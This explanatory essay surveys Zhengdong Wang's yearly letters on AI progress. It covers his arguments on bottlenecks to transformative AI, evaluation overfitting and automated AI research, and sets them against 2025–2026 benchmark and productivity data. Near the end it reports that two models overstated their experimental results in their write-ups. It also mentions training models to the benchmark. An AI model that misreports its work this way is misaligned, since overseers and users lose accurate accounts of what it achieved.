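# Zhengdong Wang's annual letters and essays on AI progress

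## The blog, its author and its readers

Zhengdong Wang lives in London and is a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At the end of each year he posts a long letter on his personal website. It opens with an essay on AI progress, followed by notes on books, travel and his own habits. Three arguments run through his writing: that transformative AI is hard to achieve (2023), that AI masters whatever researchers can measure (2024), and that computing power drives progress (2025). Over the same years he changed his mind about artificial general intelligence. He told Jackson Dahl in *AI's Reluctant Believer*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Dialectic, that he used to think it would not arrive in his lifetime and now thinks it will.

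Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, though people dispute the exact definition. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. The Bitter Lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods using more compute beat methods that rely on human expertise.

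Researchers use scored tests called evaluations, or "evals", to judge whether a model has improved. They overfit to an evaluation when they raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking through web pages, to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

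### Career

Wang told Dahl that he enjoyed his software internships but could see where the work was going after two or three months, whereas he could not see where research questions would end. He moved to London around 2021 and has worked as a research engineer since. According to a summary of his latest letter, *2025 Letter* on the site Erdscribe, he felt he had come to the field too late at a school science fair in 2015, in an undergraduate machine learning course, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and then when he took the job at DeepMind.

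His research has mostly concerned agents. He is one of 93 co-authors on *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on SIMA, an agent that plays video games on instruction. Like a human player, SIMA receives only the picture on the screen and an instruction in plain English, and it acts through keystrokes and mouse movements. The team trained it on more than ten 3D environments.

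The agent was hard to score because a commercial game has no built-in way to report whether a player has carried out an arbitrary request. The team wrote software to read text off the screen and paid people to judge recordings. On one set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, the judges passed 34% of the agent's attempts, 11% of those by a version that received no instructions, and 60% of those by experienced human players. The human players' score was not higher partly because the judges marked down unnecessary detours and partly because they disagreed about ambiguous tasks. People who work on such projects learn how much a score depends on who defines it, and that became the theme of Wang's 2024 letter.

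The successor, SIMA 2, runs on a small version of Google's Gemini model. The reference list of *VISTA* (2026), a later paper on visual reasoning, also lists Wang as an author of *SIMA 2*. SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, tested the agent on Minecraft, which it had never trained on. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. Ordinary Gemini models did badly in the ten training environments, where the small one succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%. The team concluded that skill at acting in a 3D world does not emerge from training on text and images, and that developers have to train for it deliberately. After this training, the agent scored lower than the original model, in relative terms by about 15% on a mathematics test and about 20% on a science test, which the team considered a minor loss.

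Between the two SIMA papers, Wang worked on Mariner, a DeepMind agent that operates a web browser. In his *2024 letter* (2024) he describes the last sprint before its release that December and reports, with some pride, the best result then known on WebVoyager, a set of everyday web tasks such as finding a well-reviewed salmon recipe that takes under half an hour. Letting the agent search through several possible courses of action, instead of following one, added 7%. These are all team projects, and the first SIMA paper lists its authors alphabetically, so they show what Wang has worked on but little about his own share.

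### The form of the letters

Zhengdong Wang took the form from Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, whose letters he calls "the whole inspiration for mine." Dan Wang describes his own letters as a year in review. His *2025 letter* starts with a joke about how humourless both Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party are, then moves on to AI, electricity supply and Chinese manufacturing. He supports a thesis with observation and anecdote, and makes his own tastes plain. Zhengdong Wang applies this method to his own field. The letter is the only deadline he sets himself, and he keeps it up for a reason he took from Dan Wang, that having a letter due every December makes its author more observant during the year.

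The 2024 letter, dated 29 December, shows how Wang uses the form. In the opening essay, he asks what it means to give a model a capability. He answers partly by reprinting test questions at length and partly through comic scenes. In one, two pundits argue about a mathematics exam. In another, the staff of a baseball team from the film *Moneyball* recruit AI agents based on their statistics. The letter then moves on to science fiction, a defence of Taiwanese food against Japanese, a run for a bus in Boston, and a photograph of the family's new branding iron for cakes.

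Wang's comments on science fiction bear on his views about AI. He is impatient with stories in which a machine is too clever for anyone to resist, and he sees the same move in real arguments about superhuman persuasion. In these accounts of AI catastrophe, the machine talks a human into doing whatever it cannot do alone. He concedes that the argument may turn out to be right, but says that so far he has been able to stop listening and remain "firmly unpersuaded." This reply is incomplete because it covers only the persuasion a person notices, and Wang admits in the same passage that advertising works on him more than he knows.

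In 2022 Wang praised the cartoon *Star Trek: Lower Decks* for its lack of cynicism and disliked Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which a few brilliant people predict the course of history. Both judgements fit the later letters fairly well, since he still distrusts claims to foresee a whole society. In the 2023 letter he wrote that people will build a machine they agree is AGI before they agree on a definition of it, a line Dahl picked out three years later. In his personal notes that year he hoped that his good habits would reinforce one another, but a year later he had given up that hope and wrote of trade-offs.

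### Life in the laboratory

In his 2024 letter, Wang describes the working day of an unnamed researcher who is visiting London to help finish Mariner. After his morning coffee, the researcher checks his experiments, which a good researcher will have kept running overnight. An experiment is code that runs on machines around the world to answer one question, such as whether a model does better after training on Wikipedia or on Reddit comments. The result is a line on a chart, with training progress along the bottom and a test score up the side, and he wants the line to go up. Wang thinks most researchers spend too little time asking whether the score means what they think it means.

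He is frank about the drawbacks of his job. Three years of doing one thing full time made him better at it, "but at the cost of breadth, and even curiosity." He would not undo the choice, because he shudders at how little he knew when he graduated. But he was reading less than he wanted, practising less Chinese and less music, and his hamstrings had tightened from sitting. In mid-2024 he had four open-ended projects at once: two pieces of research, a piece of writing and a house move. He did them one at a time, lost sleep, and felt guilty about the other three. His remedy was an unbroken 21-day holiday, on the advice of the mathematician John Littlewood, though he expected to think about work during it.

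Wang also declares his love for London in the letter, calling it one of the world's two AI hubs. The other is the Bay Area, which he finds provincial. He writes that people there test a stranger's seriousness by whether he recognises certain proper nouns, such as the AI company Anthropic. He devised an equally arrogant test of his own and found that very many "thought leaders" had never heard of George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the Cold War policy of containment. He says London has its own snobbery (one should raise a glass and not clink it), but he prefers it because the great British sin is to take oneself too seriously.

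Dan Wang, who moved back to the Bay Area in 2025, makes a similar complaint with more sympathy. He calls San Francisco and Beijing the two most insular cities he has lived in, and describes party guests who expect AI to solve manufacturing and climate change. He also calls Silicon Valley the most meritocratic part of America and the best place in the world for a clever young person. The two men's agreement on insularity is weaker evidence than it would be from independent writers, since Zhengdong Wang models his letters on Dan Wang's and both like history and novels. Dan Wang's praise helps balance Zhengdong Wang's account of the Bay Area, which he writes as a visitor who has chosen the rival city.

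*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune* in August 2026, gave a much harsher account of DeepMind. It relied mainly on three current employees and one former employee, all unnamed. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next large model, had by then missed three release deadlines, and the engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding ability the previous summer. One of them had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that people burn out under constant crunch. Google replied that the field is intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly expressed excitement about the work.

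London's position also looked less secure than it had in Wang's letter. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it from London, had just given up the title of chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, working from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over daily operations. Staff told Nolan there was steady background pressure to move things there. A Google spokesperson denied any shift of power and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

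Timing explains part of the difference between the two accounts. Wang was writing in the month of Mariner's release, while Nolan's sources were talking after months of delays and departures. But in any year, a serving employee is unlikely to report missed deadlines or quarrels with management in a signed letter. Wang's employer and colleagues may read his letters, and he marks the views as his own. He can describe what the work is like and how it affects one person who likes it. Nolan's sources could be blunt because they were anonymous, though four people in a bad summer are not a fair sample of a laboratory. Both accounts describe overwork, and this agreement is some evidence that the problem was real, because Wang had no grievance to press.

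In the 2026 interview, Wang advises people who resent that a few companies are deciding the future of AI to "just get involved." Nolan's reporting casts some doubt on this advice. Some of Wang's colleagues had got involved. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 after months of internal advocacy that he said achieved nothing. Wang's stronger answer to concentrated power is competition between companies. But the engineer working 60-hour weeks blamed those hours on the race to catch up, so competition also has drawbacks for people inside the laboratories.

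### Readers

The letters' first readers are friends and colleagues. Wang thanks eleven people for discussing the ideas in the 2024 letter and reading drafts. One of them, Allison Tam, co-wrote the first SIMA paper, and another, Avraham Ruderman, is thanked in it for help with its research tasks. Two others, Gavin Leech and Hugh Zhang, worked on studies of overfitting that Wang cites in the letter. He also acknowledges support from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he quotes approvingly. Friends and colleagues can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, but their praise is weaker evidence that the arguments would persuade someone who had not been part of these discussions.

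The 2025 letter reached a wider audience. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the blogging software WordPress, recommended it in January 2026 alongside Dan Wang's 2025 letter. In *two links* (2026), he told readers that following every link in Zhengdong Wang's letter would give them "the most complete view of everything happening in AI." He praised the letter as a guide to the field but offered no opinion on whether its thesis is right. Dahl, who discovered Zhengdong Wang through the letter, was moved by its argument. He wrote that the letter "blew me away" and recorded a conversation of more than two hours with Wang.

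Wang may seem more confident to people who know the letter only second-hand than he did to Dahl. In Erdscribe's summary of the *2025 Letter*, Wang argues that the growth of compute "will continue" and that anyone who feels late has missed the exponential. Dahl puts the claim more cautiously, saying that a slowdown would be stranger than more of the same. In the Dialectic interview, Wang acknowledged that defining AGI may be hopeless, and that AI could overtake humans and still know hardly anything about reality.

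## The 2023 argument that transformative AI is hard to achieve

Wang made the earliest of his three arguments in June 2023, when he and Arjun Ramani, a business and economics correspondent at *The Economist*, published *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* in the online magazine The Gradient. They were responding to a plan Demis Hassabis once described, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Ramani and Wang wanted to temper expectations without calling the plan impossible. They built their case from objections that economists, historians and AI researchers had already made. David Mathers, who shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "pretty shallow" but found most of its lines of thought worth considering.

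Ramani and Wang define transformative AI "in terms of its observed economic impact." They distrust any list of tasks drawn up in advance, because it might omit the ones that matter. Instead, they measure growth in output per person in the world's leading economy, where the trend has never exceeded 3% a year, even with electricity, computers and the internet. Transformative AI would push the trend above 3%, and growth might then keep accelerating. This bar is so high that they would count an AI that had the impact of the steam engine as an important but "prosaic" technology. Someone who uses the looser definition, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could therefore accept much of the essay and still expect transformative AI.

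### Bottlenecks

The argument starts from the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that when productivity rises unevenly, the sectors that improve least can hold back the whole economy. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where AI speeds up the writing but not the construction. Because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings, buildings become relatively more expensive and take up more of people's spending. Writing a hundred times faster might only double the size of the economy.

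Such a limit comes from the work that people must still do. Suppose 100 people do all the work, 50 writing and 50 building, and every unit of output needs both in fixed proportion. AI then takes over all the writing. Output stays the same at first, because there are still only 50 builders. If the 50 writers become builders, output doubles, and further improvements in writing can't raise it any more. If AI instead makes writing a hundred times faster, output rises by a factor of 1.98, close to Ramani and Wang's figure. In general, if people must still do a share *f* of the original work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*f*, so it can rise at most tenfold if a tenth of the work remains.

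Real economies are less rigid than this, and Ramani and Wang say in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes. But they see the same pattern in recent history. Technology made televisions and food cheap, while healthcare and education, which still need a lot of labour, took a growing share of income.

Ramani and Wang apply the argument to research as well. If a discovery requires both summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes, automating only the summaries still leaves scientists held up by the lab work. This matters for forecasts of runaway growth, which usually rely on AI speeding up invention. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who holds that if some steps of invention resist automation, there will be no acceleration at all, rather than a slower one.

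### Hard problems and slow adoption

Ramani and Wang's first example of a bottleneck, or work that resists improvement, is robotics. In 2023, control of fine movement lagged far behind language models, and tying shoelaces was still an unsolved problem. Housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve much physical work, so they thought rapid growth would hardly be possible without better robots.

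Their other main technical obstacle is know-how that nobody has written down. They borrow an example from Dan Wang: a novice with a fine kitchen and a very detailed recipe will probably still cook a poor dinner. In their own jobs, they kept running into questions that some expert could answer but that had no good answer online or in books. An AI might have to learn such things by doing the work, and they found it hard to imagine anyone letting it learn by running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

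The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan later argued similarly in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, at the pace those organisations allow. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether AI might instead transfer skills learned in games, code and simulations to such work. Narayanan agreed that this was what to watch for.

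Even capable AI may spread slowly. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. Ramani and Wang add that people may prefer some things because a human made them, and that AI can create work as well as remove it, for instance by helping an opponent of new housing write a 1,000-page objection that someone must then answer. They also argue that if investors expected AI to bring great wealth or great danger, this should push up long-term real interest rates, which were low in 2023. The low rates are evidence only of what investors believed at the time, which could be wrong.

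Ramani and Wang argue that these obstacles must be considered together, since overcoming only some of them may not be enough. If there were five independent obstacles, each with an 80% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five would be only about a third. But the obstacles may not be independent. The most common reply they heard was that AI would soon automate AI research, and that the resulting intelligence would overcome the rest. They answered that many of the same obstacles also apply to automating AI research, so researchers might have to solve the other problems before they could build an AI to solve them.

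*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a later version of the reply. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's lists of things it cannot do will be irrelevant. If that happens, one advance would remove many obstacles at once, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake.

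### Automating the remaining tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) challenge the economic side of the argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how much growth these prevent.

Part of their answer is that fixed proportions are too strict an assumption. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another, and it is zero when proportions are fixed. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks in practically unlimited quantity. With an elasticity of one half, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under fixed proportions. Even if people must do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is only a third, output rises eightfold.

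These numbers are generous in two ways. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range of elasticities from studies of capital and labour, which may not describe substitution between tasks well. They also concede that AI labour would not be unlimited, since all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

More importantly, they argue that the ceiling disappears if AI takes over the remaining tasks too. As *f* falls towards zero, 1/*f* grows without limit. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy can build more machines and more AI workers. A company today can reinvest its profits in factories, but investment can't quickly produce more adults. Once AI can replace people, extra output pays for more AI workers, which produce more output.

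In one of their models, growth passes 30% a year if a digital worker costs about $15,000 and society saves a fifth of its income, a historically ordinary share. The $15,000 figure is based on an uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. They judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI could do most or all human tasks.

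The two papers share most of their economics but differ over whether the last tasks will be automated. On regulation, Ramani and Wang compare AI to nuclear power, which stalled. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because states that wanted them badly enough often obtained them, and AI would offer enormous economic and military advantages. They also note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated the bans. Their argument better supports the claim that regulation would only delay AI than the claim that AI would be adopted everywhere, since a country can race to build AI for its army and still keep it out of its courtrooms.

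### The Remote Labor Index

Of the essay's three premises, the technical one has weakened most. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a good measure of the change because it scores AI agents on whole paid projects. Its 240 past projects came mostly from freelancers on Upwork and include architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

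In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. By November the figure had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 17.9% for the previous version.

Better equipment explains part of the rise in scores. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But employers can supply the same equipment, so the higher scores reflect what AI can now do for them.

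The scores also bear on the claim that tacit knowledge would keep AI out of skilled work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they asked the judges for an overall verdict instead. Agents now pass that test on two projects in five, although nobody has fully written down what passing requires. (Wang discussed the difficulty of turning some abilities into tests in his 2024 letter.) This seriously weakens the claim, though the agents still fail on the other three in five.

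The index leaves out physical labour, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of the economy's work. Ramani and Wang expected much the same jobs to hold back growth. In July the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on work that takes people longer, but they still could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music. When each step of a project depends on the others, one short task that AI cannot do may hold up all the rest.

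Robotics is also improving. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of robot control in simulation, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. A simulation leaves out the cost of building and maintaining real machines, so the difficulty of automating physical work remains the strongest part of the technical premise.

Ramani and Wang's remarks about scale have held up worst. They quoted an industry analysis that called another tenfold increase in compute impractical, and they read OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a hint that scale was losing its appeal. But Wang made compute the subject of his 2025 letter, and in November 2026 Anthropic was comparing its new model with GPT-6 Astra.

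### Productivity and hiring

The economic premises have held up better so far. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It had risen 2.2% over the year to the second quarter, according to the bureau's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau also puts average annual growth over the current business cycle, through the end of 2025, at 2.2%. These figures show no acceleration, and by Ramani and Wang's definition AI is not yet transformative.

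Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a more striking figure from the same agency. But 3.6% is a single quarter's change expressed as an annual rate, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with physical work lagging, though one quarter is weak evidence for this too.

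Effects are visible at the company level, below the national totals. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combined 34.8 million American job postings with data on the use of AI agents, and measured a company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with total agent use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, with the slowdown concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, so something else about these companies might explain part of the result. Slower growth in postings also does not mean faster economic growth. In the writers-and-builders illustration, output rises only when the displaced writers find work as builders.

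Some evidence suggests that work is shifting as well as shrinking. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The finding fits the bottleneck argument that demand moves towards work AI cannot do alone, though OpenAI has an interest in that finding.

Slow growth today does not settle the dispute, partly because the third quarter ended before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and companies need time to reorganise around a new tool. Bad measurement is a weaker explanation for the slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

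A deeper reason is that bottlenecks can push growth towards the end of automation. Suppose, in the fixed-proportion illustration, that AI takes over another 1% of the original work every year and displaced workers move to the remaining work. Output rises by about 1% in the first year and about 2% a year halfway through. It doubles in the year when the remaining share falls from 2% to 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same pattern in their more flexible model. Both sides should therefore expect ordinary productivity growth while much of the work still needs people, so such growth is little evidence of whether AI will eventually do the last tasks.

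Economic output is also a poor indicator of how dangerous AI is. Ramani and Wang argued that an AI capable of threatening humanity's existence would have to overcome the same obstacles as one that transformed the economy, and they thought bias and misuse were more pressing concerns. But several of those obstacles, such as licensing rules and customers who prefer a human, slow sales without making a system less capable. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI could pose a serious military risk even while human preferences held back measured output.

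## The 2024 letter: AI masters what can be measured

Wang wrote in his 2023 letter that people will agree a machine is AGI before they agree on a definition. So far they have agreed on neither. *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay, notes that the leading laboratories all informally name AGI as their goal, with little consensus on what it means. *Winter Garden*, a January 2026 essay on the writer Robin Sloan's website, declares that AGI is here, but grants that most of the physical world is out of reach for today's models and that they struggle with many other tasks. Someone else could accept the same facts and conclude that AGI has not arrived.

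Wang's *2024 letter* starts from disagreements about what AI's results show. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the mathematician Terence Tao both accept that AI can solve hard mathematics problems, but Wang thinks they differ over how far this shows general reasoning. Under the slogan "the model does the eval," he proposes to talk about evaluations instead of abilities, because people who disagree about whether a model can reason can still agree on its test score.

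### Why evaluations are imperfect

A chess program's win rate measures exactly what its makers want, but researchers building a general model have no such number, and they have to choose between versions of the model every day. They need tests that return a score quickly and are legible, by which Wang means quantitative and public. Few of the things they care about can be tested this way, so they settle for approximations.

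Wang illustrates the problem with a story about a researcher who must choose between a model trained on Wikipedia and one trained on Reddit comments. The researcher first thinks of judging them by the company's share price. His boss prefers the SAT, the American university entrance exam, because it is quick to mark and seen as a sign of intelligence. The Wikipedia model gets a perfect score, so the researcher releases it, but it flops because it is boring, and the public would have loved the Reddit model. The SAT may well have ranked the models correctly on knowledge, but the mistake was to assume that the more knowledgeable model would also be more popular.

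Real tests have the same weakness. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with questions on subjects such as medical procedure, farmland and moral philosophy. By the end of 2024 the leading models answered 80 to 90% of them correctly. Wang finds it hard to imagine anyone who understands language failing MMLU, so passing is a necessary sign of understanding, but not a sufficient one, because a system might pass without understanding. Researchers once overlooked this possibility with chess, which they thought a machine would need general intelligence to play well.

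Wang complains that researchers who choose between models by MMLU score every day treat the test as almost a definition of understanding. He adds that every model the major laboratories had released so far improved on MMLU, since a lower score looks bad whatever the reason. He concludes that AI researchers do research only when they choose the evaluation, and that the rest of the time "they're just optimizing a number." *Successful language model evals*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, argues more mildly that evaluations act as incentives for the whole field and that a key job of a team's leader is to decide which one to optimise.

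Wang's version goes too far. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, so the number to optimise never changes. In October 2024, original research on the contest's code produced Muon, a new training method that cut the time by 21%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists Muon among the deep contributions humans have made to the contest. Muon's inventors were plainly doing research, even though they did not need to choose the number they were optimising.

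### What people can and cannot state

Wang optimistically concludes from his slogan that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state." He argues that strong researchers with a clear target always find a way to reach it, and that the algorithm matters less than outsiders think. He takes his examples from the laboratories' own accounts. Noam Brown of OpenAI described the company's reasoning models as partly the result of letting a model think for longer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said its model could already interpret images, so the team gave it screenshots and trained it to indicate where to click.

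Wang also expects more problems to become suitable for AI. He borrows Demis Hassabis's criteria for a suitable problem, which are a huge number of possible solutions to search, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Go and protein structure met all three from the start. The measure of success is the hardest to supply, but Wang thinks human ingenuity can supply what other problems lack. He also thinks cheaper compute makes every evaluation faster to run.

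His examples are all successes, though, and a clear target is not enough. Mathematicians have had precise statements of some problems for decades without solving them. His optimistic conclusion therefore depends heavily on compute getting cheaper, the subject of his next letter.

His sceptical conclusion is that "we will fall short on every capability we struggle to state," and he gives several reasons why people might struggle. Researchers know how to run a study of scaling laws, but they cannot say what led Jared Kaplan and his colleagues to apply such laws to AI. A novel becomes a classic only after readers have lived with it for years. Wang calls this obstacle Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, because market prices also emerge from many people's actions and nobody can work them out beforehand. People struggle to state what justice is because they have many definitions and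 do not trust one another's.

The Kaplan example does not support the conclusion. An evaluation needs a way to recognise a good result, not a recipe for producing one. Nobody can write down the steps that lead to a new training method, but anyone with enough computers can check whether the method works. By Wang's reasoning, AI should eventually master such discoveries. Novels and justice are better examples because people disagree about whether the result is good.

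### Whether the predictions can fail

"Can state" is so loose that neither conclusion can be falsified. Wang could explain a model's failure on a test by saying that nobody had stated the ability properly, and its success at something vague by saying that the ability could be stated after all. His criteria for an evaluation partly solve this problem, because people can check whether a test meets them before any model takes it. He says an evaluation must be legible, fast, and either useful in itself or a good approximation of an ability people want.

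The optimistic conclusion also needs a deadline, because without one any failure can be explained as AI not having succeeded yet. Wang says only "very soon." A good test case is EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether AI learns from experience. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that models struggled with it. A few months of failure don't contradict Wang's conclusion, but several more years would count against it.

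The sceptical conclusion has a different weakness, which is that people keep finding ways to test what they previously could not. *rTaste* (2026) evaluates whether research agents have taste, meaning good judgement about early-stage research, and it cites other new benchmarks for judging scientific ideas. If the conclusion covers only what nobody has yet turned into a test, it describes where AI stands today rather than a lasting limit. Tests can also use human judges instead of a written definition, as the Remote Labor Index does.

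### Theorems and test scores

Wang predicted that AI would "almost surely" prove unproven theorems very soon, and in 2026 it did. That November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To compute the permanent, one picks a number from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them together, and adds up the products for every possible choice. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion choices. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, and a familiar shortcut computes it in a few thousand steps for a grid that size. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications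 needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Mathematics suits Wang's argument unusually well because the target is exact and the checking is automatic. A proof is also what mathematicians wanted, so the test measures the goal itself rather than a proxy.

His half-joking suggestion that AI might achieve everything on his list in 2025 was wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that by the end of that year, the best score on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks that Wang cites in the letter, had risen from 24.5% to 72.6%, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40.7%. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult test, was only 37.2%, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. But some of these tests came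 within reach in 2026. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in the year and its Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Wang's most specific prediction was that AI would soon saturate RE-Bench, meaning that scores would be too close to the top to distinguish between good models. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The best AI score was 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, although the later score covers only five of the seven problems. The theoretical maximum is about 1.8, so by this measure there was still room to improve.

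Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 9% for the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On that measure, the prediction came true in little more than a year. It was not a bold one, though, since Epoch AI and its partners surveyed 421 forecasters and their median guess for the end of 2025 was 1.1, almost exactly right.

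Wang expected that once models had passed all the evaluations, people would have to choose new ones again. This is already happening. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal essay, estimates what replacements would cost. If METR added 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each one for comparison, the attempts alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Expertise is running short too. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, laboratories had undergraduates write their questions, then PhDs, then leading specialists, and the models now catch the specialists'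 mistakes.

### Best and reliable performance

A single score also doesn't show how often a model can repeat its success. In Wang's letter, a sceptical pundit points out that some models solve hard mathematics problems but fail to identify 9.11 as less than 9.9. An optimistic pundit replies that researchers can add that question to the evaluation, and the next model will get it right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this exchange. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, which favours the optimist. But when the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, those five averaged 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure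 a model's best performance and hide its worst.

The difference matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. It may finish the task more often if it can notice and correct its errors, as a person would.

Tests built from real work show a similar gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues say developers sometimes train AI to the benchmark, the way students are coached for the SAT, a comparison close to Wang's own. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them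 led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### Automating AI research

Wang correctly predicted "much confusion" about whether AI was automating research or only speeding up a researcher's routine tasks, as a calculator does. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, uses both descriptions when it says that AI can now "automate a major component of AI R&D, speeding up all the humans" who work on it.

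METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides good evidence of the speedup. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. People were involved throughout, so the result does not show that AI could have done the work alone.

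In a test closer to full automation, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

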